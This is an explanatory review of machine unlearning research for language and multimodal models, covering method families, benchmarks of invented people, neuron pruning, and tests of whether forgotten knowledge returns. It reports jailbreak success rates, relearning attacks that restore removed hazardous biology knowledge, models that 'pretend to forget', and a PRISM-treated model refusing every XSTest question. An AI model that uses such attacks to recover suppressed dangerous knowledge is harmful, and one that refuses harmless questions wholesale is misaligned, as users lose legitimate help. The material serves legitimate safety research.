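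Data sharding adapts SISA, which trains a separate model on each part of the data. In one version for language models, several teacher models each learn from one segment, and a single student model learns from the teachers. After a deletion request, the student is retrained on the averaged predictions of the teachers that were not trained on the segment containing the data to be deleted. Knowledge distillation also trains a student to copy a teacher, but the developer alters the teacher's predictions. A method called deliberate imagination raises the teacher's probabilities for alternatives to a memorized word, so the student learns to continue the text differently.

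Methods that use extra learnable layers insert a small new layer into the network and train only that layer to forget, leaving the original weights frozen. Each later request gets its own layer, and a formula then merges the layers into one, so the approach may suit sequential unlearning. Task vectors, the basis of SKU and SSU, are another type of method.

The last type applies subtraction to small added modules. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a large model with limited computing resources, freezes the main weights and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to them. After training such a module on toxic text, the developer reverses the sign of B, so the product BA becomes −BA and the module pushes the model away from toxicity. Reversing the signs of both matrices would leave the product unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel.

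### Steering a model through its prompt

In-context unlearning suits developers who can use a model through a company's interface but cannot change its weights. Pawelczyk and colleagues introduced it in *In-Context Unlearning* (2023) and tested it on text classification. Suppose a model has learned that a certain film review is positive, and the reviewer wants that example forgotten. The developer writes a prompt that begins with the review and the wrong label, "negative", followed by several other reviews with their correct labels and then the new review to be classified. The wrong label is meant to cancel the influence of the original example, and the correct labels are meant to keep the model's other judgements steady. Liu and colleagues also put Larimar in this category. Larimar attaches an external memory to a language model so that an operator can add or delete facts there.

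The verdicts that Liu and colleagues give on each type are below. A "yes" marks a goal at which they think the type excels.

| Type of method | Accuracy | Locality | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based, reversed loss | yes | – | yes |
| Gradient-based, no reversed loss | – | yes | – |
| Data sharding | yes | yes | – |
| Knowledge distillation | – | yes | – |
| Extra learnable layers | yes | yes | yes |
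| Task vectors | yes | – | yes |
| Operations on small added modules | yes | – | yes |
| In-context unlearning | yes | yes | – |

These are judgements from the literature, since nobody had run all eight types on the same model and the same forget set. Only extra layers do well on all three goals, but Liu and colleagues warn that they may need a lot of computing power. Data sharding gets two marks, although they call the original SISA scheme infeasible for generative models. Task vectors get no mark for preserving the model's usefulness, even though Liu's own SKU is a task vector method that was presented as doing so. Liu and colleagues attribute the missing mark to the instability found in the SSU paper.

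(Another table in the survey, which lists methods by application, appears to have the two gradient labels the wrong way round. It places NPO among the methods without reversed loss, contrary to the explanation in the text.)

### Forgotten outputs and remaining knowledge

Liu and colleagues call in-context unlearning incomplete because it changes only the immediate output and leaves the knowledge in the weights. By their output-based definition, however, it can succeed completely, because accuracy is 1 if the added prompt stops every unwanted output. None of their three formulas refers to the weights, so the objection relies on a standard that they left out of the definition.

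Defining what counts as the model resolves some of the conflict. If g′ is an online service that puts the extra examples in front of every question, it may well no longer produce the unwanted outputs. If g′ is only the weights, it is identical to g, so nothing has been removed. The second definition is the relevant one for downloadable models, since anyone who runs one can leave out the added prompt.

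The conflict also extends to methods that do change the weights. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA2 and Mistral models to respond to a tag in the prompt. When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should answer "forgot" if the tag names Paris, but answer normally if it names Japan. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model answered "forgot" in 85% of the cases where it should have, and answered correctly in 80% of the others. On a separate set of questions about world facts, the figures were 92.3% and 42.7%, so it often failed to answer questions it should have answered.

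Takashiro and colleagues then found that the correct answer appeared in the models' middle layers and remained until the last layer, where "forgot" replaced it. In their words, the models "pretend to forget". The models still held the knowledge even though their weights had changed, so a change in the weights is not evidence of removal. The result doesn't show that NPO or SKU works the same way, because Takashiro and colleagues' models had to keep the knowledge in order to answer when the tag named something else. But the objection that Liu and colleagues raise only against in-context unlearning may apply to other methods too.

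Takashiro and colleagues object to the original method for a different reason. They argue that a false label teaches the model to give a wrong answer rather than to forget. Pawelczyk and colleagues' method scored 0% on forgetting in their test. This score counts against the method less than it seems to, because the test accepted only the answer "forgot" as a success, and the method was never designed to produce that answer.

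### The case for unlearning as a safety tool

Liu and colleagues identify five uses for unlearning in generative models: preventing harmful answers, meeting privacy requests, protecting copyright, reducing invented facts and reducing bias. For invented facts, the aim is only to stop the model from giving a particular false answer, with no guarantee that its next answer will be true.

Their most ambitious claim is that unlearning is a cheaper alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the SKU paper they had already criticized RLHF for the amount of computing it requires, and here they add the expense of paying annotators. They argue that unlearning needs only negative examples, meaning outputs the model should not produce. Users report these anyway, and red teams, who attack a model to find its faults, produce more. Unlearning usually takes about as much computing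 as fine-tuning.

The claim that unlearning takes fewer computing resources than RLHF is plausible. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) agree in *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning*, and cite two studies in which unlearning took less time. They add that most studies don't measure efficiency systematically. The difference would also be smaller if unlearning were compared with direct preference optimization, which trains on people's preferences without a reinforcement learning stage.

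The claim about negative examples is weaker, because they are enough only if a developer accepts damage to the rest of the model. SKU also trained on normal questions, and NPO performed best on TOFU when combined with training on the retain set. SKU's negative examples also depended on human labour, since people had labelled them for research on RLHF. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such datasets help with unlearning.

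RLHF also shows a model which answers people prefer, while unlearning marks some answers as bad without specifying what should replace them. A model that responds to a dangerous question with nonsense has met the accuracy goal, but most developers would want a clear refusal. Unlearning looks more convincing as an addition to RLHF than as a replacement, and Feng and colleagues recommend combining the two.

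### Difficulties that the survey acknowledges

Liu and colleagues regard copyright as harder than privacy or harmful content because a book is difficult to separate from everything else a model has learned, and it isn't clear what the model should say instead. They criticize their own SSU and other methods because training on random or substituted text can make a model less useful and more prone to inventing facts. They also don't know whether an attacker could recover a protected book by asking about a similar one.

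The same entanglement affects other targets. Tests on TOFU showed that models often lose facts outside the set they were meant to forget, and image generators that unlearn one artist's style may change how they draw others. A method that generalizes well has to affect more than the examples it was given, and the broader its effect, the more likely it is to damage related knowledge that should be kept. Liu and colleagues say that SKU eased this trade-off for harmful knowledge, but that nobody had verified whether it would do so for other targets.

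There was also little theory for predicting when a method would work. The survey's main example of such theory was the result on NPO's slower collapse, which concerns damage to the model and does not guarantee that the unwanted knowledge is gone. Unlearning might not last either, because developers keep updating their models, and an update can bring in new unwanted material or something close to what the model had unlearned.

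Deliberate attacks are a further risk. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that adapted its prompts to each target and got past the safeguards of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini models of that time in nearly every attempt. The result is a warning about how fast attacks improve, but it doesn't measure how unlearning fails, because those models had undergone safety training rather than unlearning.

The survey's last concern is measurement. Many studies, including the SKU paper, use a language model to judge whether answers are harmful. These models have biases, and their judgments can change with the wording of their instructions. SKU's effect on harmful answers is too large to be easily explained by this, but small differences between methods may come from the judging model as much as from the models being tested.

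### A classification by target

Feng and colleagues, most of them at Zhejiang University, call Liu and colleagues' survey the most relevant earlier work, but object that it sorts methods by technique, which in their view groups together studies with different aims. They first classify methods by what the model should forget. Point-wise unlearning targets particular samples, such as one document, while concept-wise unlearning targets everything that expresses an idea, such as toxicity. They then separate methods that change the model's weights from those that don't.

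The 2024 survey classes two of Liu's own methods, SKU and SSU, together as task vector methods. Feng and colleagues put SKU under concept-wise unlearning, because it targets harmful answers in general, and SSU under point-wise unlearning, because it targets particular books. They also group SSU with methods that locate the relevant weights before editing them, not with task vector methods. Their division by target is more useful for choosing a test. A test for a book needs to check its actual passages, whereas harmful advice can take too many forms to list, so a test for it has to sample new ones.

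Classifications also differ on which methods change the weights. One method trains two small models and uses the difference between their predictions to correct a large model whose weights the developer can't access. Liu and colleagues classify this as parameter optimization, under knowledge distillation. Feng and colleagues classify it as a method that leaves the weights unchanged, which describes the large model better.

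The two surveys agree on the central point that success should be defined by outputs, and Feng and colleagues criticize methods that break only the link between one prompt and one response. But Liu and colleagues require that no prompt produce the unwanted output, while Feng and colleagues average the probability of that output over prompts. A tester can estimate this average from a sample, but it can look excellent even when one rare prompt still brings out the whole text, which is all an attacker needs.

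Feng and colleagues judge methods by completeness, utility and efficiency. Completeness and utility roughly match accuracy and locality in the 2024 survey. The survey's goals don't include efficiency, although running time was one of the three concerns in Liu's first unlearning paper. The newer scheme doesn't list generalizability separately, because concept-wise unlearning already covers examples that the method never saw.

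They also reject retraining as the gold standard for generative models because it is expensive, similar material can remain in the data, and two training runs on the same data can produce different models. They therefore leave SISA out of their detailed review, while Liu and colleagues kept data sharding as a separate type.

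## Unlearning across text and images, and later tests of removal, October 2024 to 2026

The 2024 survey's definition of success covers every possible prompt, but a tester can try only some of them. Multimodal models, which are language models that also take images as input, add more prompts to test. Such a model may fail to name a person's employer when given the person's photograph but still answer the same question in plain text. Liu's next papers studied this difference between kinds of input. Other researchers compared a model's output right after unlearning with its output after further training, which may reveal that knowledge that seemed gone had survived.

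### A benchmark of invented people

*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark covering 500 fictitious people and 153 real celebrities. GPT-4o wrote the fictitious profiles, with details such as birthplace, job and hobbies, and the photographs for them came from a website that generates artificial faces. Because the fictitious people don't exist, a model can only have learned about them from the researchers' fine-tuning. The benchmark has 20,754 questions, half with a photograph and half in text alone.

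The questions are divided into four sets. The forget set covers 5%, 10% or 15% of the invented people. The test set covers the same people with new poses in the photographs and reworded questions, to check whether the forgetting extends beyond the exact examples. The retain set covers the remaining invented people, and the celebrity set tests knowledge the model had before the fine-tuning. Scores should fall on the first two sets and hold steady on the other two, in line with the survey's three goals.

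There are also three types of task. In classification, the model picks an answer from several options. In generation, it answers freely, and the researchers measure the word overlap with the correct answer and have GPT-4o rate its factual accuracy out of 10. In the fill-in task, the model gets only the person's name and a sentence with a blank, and only an exact match counts. Results can differ between tasks, since a model may pick the right answer from a list but fail to produce it unaided.

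Liu and colleagues tried four existing methods on two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B. Three of the methods, gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO, also appeared in the test with ten books. The fourth, KL minimization, pushes the model away from the forget set while keeping its predictions on the retain set close to the original's. They also tried a system prompt, a standing instruction not to reveal private information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the forget set held 10% of the invented people, with the forget set's figure first in each cell and the retain set's second.

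| Method | LLaVA, multiple choice | LLaVA, fill-in | Idefics2, multiple choice | Idefics2, fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.2 / 46.7 | 27.0 / 28.5 | 54.5 / 47.5 | 46.6 / 43.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 43.9 / 41.9 | 20.9 / 19.5 | 37.8 / 38.2 | 31.1 / 33.6 |
| Gradient difference | 41.6 / 43.7 | 18.8 / 17.6 | 36.6 / 36.8 | 35.6 / 35.8 |
| KL minimization | 44.8 / 39.9 | 22.7 / 20.7 | 41.3 / 38.1 | 43.3 / 39.5 |
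| NPO | 47.4 / 44.8 | 22.1 / 22.3 | 42.9 / 42.4 | 41.4 / 40.0 |
| System prompt | 48.4 / 46.0 | 26.6 / 26.1 | 46.4 / 44.3 | 45.3 / 43.3 |

Gradient ascent and gradient difference caused the most forgetting, but much of this was general damage to the model. On fill-in questions, gradient ascent lowered LLaVA's score by 6 points for the people it was meant to forget and by 9 points for the people it was meant to remember. It was more selective on Idefics2, where the losses were about 15 and 10 points. The system prompt generally had the least effect, lowering both of LLaVA's forget scores by less than a point. Idefics2's scores fell more, by 8 points on the original multiple-choice questions but only 3 points on the test set's altered versions.

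As with SSU, there was little knowledge to remove. LLaVA could fill in barely a quarter of the blanks before unlearning. The main results also don't include a comparison with a model that never saw the forgotten profiles, so they don't show how close any method came to real ignorance. The 5% results need extra caution because they probably contain a copying error. Seven of the twelve multiple-choice scores on the test and retain sets are identical to two decimal places for LLaVA and Idefics2, and two different models are unlikely to match so often.

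### Unlearning from text alone or with images

Liu and colleagues tested whether unlearning in text would carry over to images by running gradient ascent on LLaVA twice, once with the text and photographs of the people to forget and once with the text alone. The version with photographs forgot more on multiple-choice questions that included an image. The text-only version forgot more on text-only multiple-choice questions and on generation and fill-in tasks, even when those tasks included a photograph.

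The version a developer would pick therefore depends on whether they test only with photographs and multiple-choice questions or ask for free answers. Part of the text-only version's advantage probably comes from damage to the model's writing, because its free answers about the retained people and the celebrities also got worse. Liu and colleagues say they observed the difference between the versions but did not find its cause.

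Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that results depended on the task in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, which tested no unlearning methods. They trained several models on invented personal data and then tried to extract it. Idefics2 output memorised email addresses in 33% of attempts when asked directly but in only 3% when the request was framed as an image classification task, so a test using only the second task would have greatly underestimated how much the model had memorised.

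Chen and colleagues also tried a defensive prompt, but its effect differed between the two models. LLaVA-1.6 refused every direct request, while Idefics2 disclosed email addresses more often than before, in 54% of attempts.

### Pruning neurons

*Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) introduces MANU, a method meant to address the imbalance between text and images. A neuron in such a model computes a single number, its activation, from its inputs. MANU identifies neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set and switches them off.

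It gives each neuron four scores. For the first, let M be the average size of the neuron's activation on inputs with images, and T the average on text alone. The score is

|M − T| / (M + T).

If M is 3 and T is 1, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. The second score makes the same comparison with the number of inputs on which the activation exceeds a threshold. The third measures how much the activations vary within each kind of input. The fourth squares the activations, which gives more weight to strong ones, sums the squares for each kind of input, applies the first formula to the two sums and takes the square root.

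For each neuron, MANU adds the four scores for the forget set and for the retain set, then divides the forget total by the retain total. It then sets the weights of the neurons with the highest ratios to zero (the top 2% in the main experiments).

The scores are an odd choice for this purpose because three of the four measure how differently a neuron responds to images and to text, not how strongly it responds to the people to be forgotten. A neuron that held a fact about someone and responded equally to a photograph and a written name would score zero on all three. Yet one would expect such neurons to hold the knowledge shared between text and images, which Liu and colleagues blame for the imbalance.

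Pruning still gave better results than the older methods. When 10% of the people were to be forgotten, it lowered LLaVA's multiple-choice score on them from 49.2% to 38.4%, while the score on the retained people fell only from 46.7% to 44.9%. Idefics2's score fell from 54.5% to 36.5% on the people to be forgotten and from 47.5% to 44.0% on the retained people. Pruning was also more selective than gradient ascent on the fill-in questions, although LLaVA still lost about 4 points on the retained people. Liu and colleagues report that pruning produced more even forgetting across text and images than the other methods did.

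Pruning more neurons soon harms retained knowledge more than it helps forgetting. When Liu and colleagues raised the share of pruned neurons from 2% to 10%, LLaVA's forget score fell by less than 4 more points, while its retain score fell by almost 11. The model then scored slightly lower on the retained people than on the forgotten ones. Liu and colleagues call MANU a preliminary study. They tested it only on invented people whom the models had recently learned about, and did not test it against attempts to recover the removed knowledge.

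*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reviews unlearning methods and sorts them by what they are intended to achieve. It classifies pruning as suppression and gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors as methods intended for removal, but notes growing evidence that many of the latter also only suppress. Zeroing a neuron permanently deletes that neuron's contribution, but other neurons may hold the same fact, so testers need to check whether the fact can come back.

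### Unlearning bias

During Liu's internship at Amazon, Liu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) developed another method, this one for removing bias. In *Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning*, they first train a copy of the model on biased answers to find the weights that bias affects most. They then train the original on fair answers, calculate how its internal activations differ between biased and fair examples, and adjust only the weights they found. On BBQ, a set of questions about groups such as the elderly or religious minorities, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 44.3% to 90.9%, while its average on six reasoning tests fell from 52.6% to 50.9%. SKU, one of the methods compared, reached 77.0% on BBQ and 48.8% on reasoning. The abstract's claim of 62.6% better reasoning is relative to gradient ascent, which had badly damaged the model.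 Ordinary fine-tuning on fair answers already reached 83.4% on BBQ, so most of the gain didn't depend on the new method. Some of the gain probably came from practice at this kind of question, because the original model got most answers wrong even when the text stated who the right person was. Liu and colleagues tested for bias only on BBQ and did not check whether it returned after further training.

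### Whether forgotten knowledge returns

The 2024 finding by Łucki and colleagues, which Dou and colleagues had cited to explain why the books returned, had already given good reason to check. Łucki and colleagues found that a small amount of further training restored most of the hazardous knowledge in models treated with representation misdirection (RMU). This method, among the strongest at the time, scrambles a model's internal activations on the unwanted topic. Łucki and colleagues did not test SKU or SSU.

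*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, September 2025) introduced PRISM, an unlearning method for text models that is meant to withstand both jailbreaks and further training. Han Yan and Liu contributed equally. To resist jailbreaks, the team trains a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to separate unwanted material from harmless material. The team also trains the probe on activations altered in the way most likely to cause errors, so that small shifts no longer make it misclassify them. The team then changes the model's weights until the probe classifies the model's activations on the forget set as harmless.

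The defence against further training uses sharpness-aware minimization, which *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) had already applied to unlearning. At each step, the training program works out which small change to the weights would do most to undo the forgetting, and then updates the model so that the forgetting holds even after that change. If L is the loss that measures how far the model still is from forgetting, g is the gradient of L and ρ is the size of the change, this is roughly the same as minimizing

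L + ρ‖g‖.

When the gradient is small, small weight changes have little effect on the forgetting, so undoing it takes larger ones. PRISM also removes the part of each forgetting step that points along the retain set's gradient, so a small enough step doesn't affect the loss on the retain set.

Yan and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Harry Potter books. After unlearning, they trained it further on material that included some of the forgotten text. In the table, "text" measures how well the model reproduces passages from the books, "facts" how well it answers questions about them, and "retained facts" how well it answers questions about the material it was meant to keep. All scores are out of 100, and the two figures are for 50 and 100 steps of further training.

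| Method | Text | Facts | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.7 → 6.8 | 0.3 → 33.0 | 46.6 → 63.2 |
| NPO with sharpness-aware minimization | 3.5 → 15.6 | 0.0 → 35.4 | 8.7 → 60.7 |
| NPO | 3.2 → 20.6 | 0.3 → 34.1 | 32.6 → 61.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.4 → 13.3 | 0.9 → 2.1 | 0.5 → 2.6 |
| Plain task vector | 99.2 → 99.2 | 33.5 → 34.3 | 61.2 → 61.2 |

PRISM held back the exact text best among the usable models, but not the facts. Its score on the facts was zero straight after unlearning and 33 after 100 steps. That later score was about the same as for NPO without added protection, and close to that of the plain task vector's model, which had hardly forgotten the books. Gradient ascent seems to resist better only because it had ruined the model, as its result in the last column shows.

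Some of this return could be new learning, since the further training included text from the books. A fair comparison would give the same training to a model that had never seen the books, but the main results include no such model. However, sharpness-aware NPO's score on retained facts (last column) also rose, from 8.7 to 60.7, although the further training did not use the retain set. Even with some overlap in subject matter, 50 more steps are very unlikely to have taught the model so much. The unlearning had probably suppressed those answers without erasing them, and may have done the same to the forgotten facts.

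RMU did worse. When the test used less of the forgotten text, RMU's score for reproducing the books rose from 0.4 to 91.9 within 50 steps, while PRISM's was only 0.1 at that point. Methods therefore differ greatly in how much further training they can withstand, although the facts returned within 100 steps with every usable method.

PRISM's protection against jailbreaks was also partial. For hazardous biology in Llama-2-7B, the success rate of one type of attack fell from 18% to zero, but two others fell only from 24% to 20% and from 38% to 29%. The model also refused every question on XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, compared with 88% before unlearning. With a plain task vector, the success rate of the second type of attack rose to 40%. SKU and SSU both build on task vectors, but the experiment included neither, so these figures don't measure their resistance to further training.

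Researchers outside Liu's group describe the same weakness. Guo, Wen and colleagues, who propose a method for finding the layers that hold the most harmful knowledge, write that existing methods often leave residues that are easy to recover. Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, single out methods that work on the model's output probabilities as vulnerable to later fine-tuning. Both groups propose competing methods and so have a reason to stress the faults of earlier ones, but PRISM's results support their claims.

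Liu's group has also begun to treat durability as a separate goal. A 2026 survey of multimodal unlearning with Liu as third author, listed on the ACL Anthology's page *Zheyuan Liu*, compares methods by deletion strength, retention, efficiency, reversibility and robustness. The last two were not among the 2024 survey's three goals. The papers Liu led in 2026 moved from unlearning to safety in long conversations and whether models detect their own mistakes when using software tools.

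### Leaving dangerous data out of training

If knowledge is so hard to remove, a developer can try to keep a model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. This figure is not directly comparable with PRISM's 100 steps, because the models, the material and the measures of success differ.

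Filtering also has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Developers also have to identify the unwanted material in advance, which is easier for a field such as virology than for one person's address scattered across the web. And because filtering works only before training, it can't fulfil a deletion request made after the model is finished.
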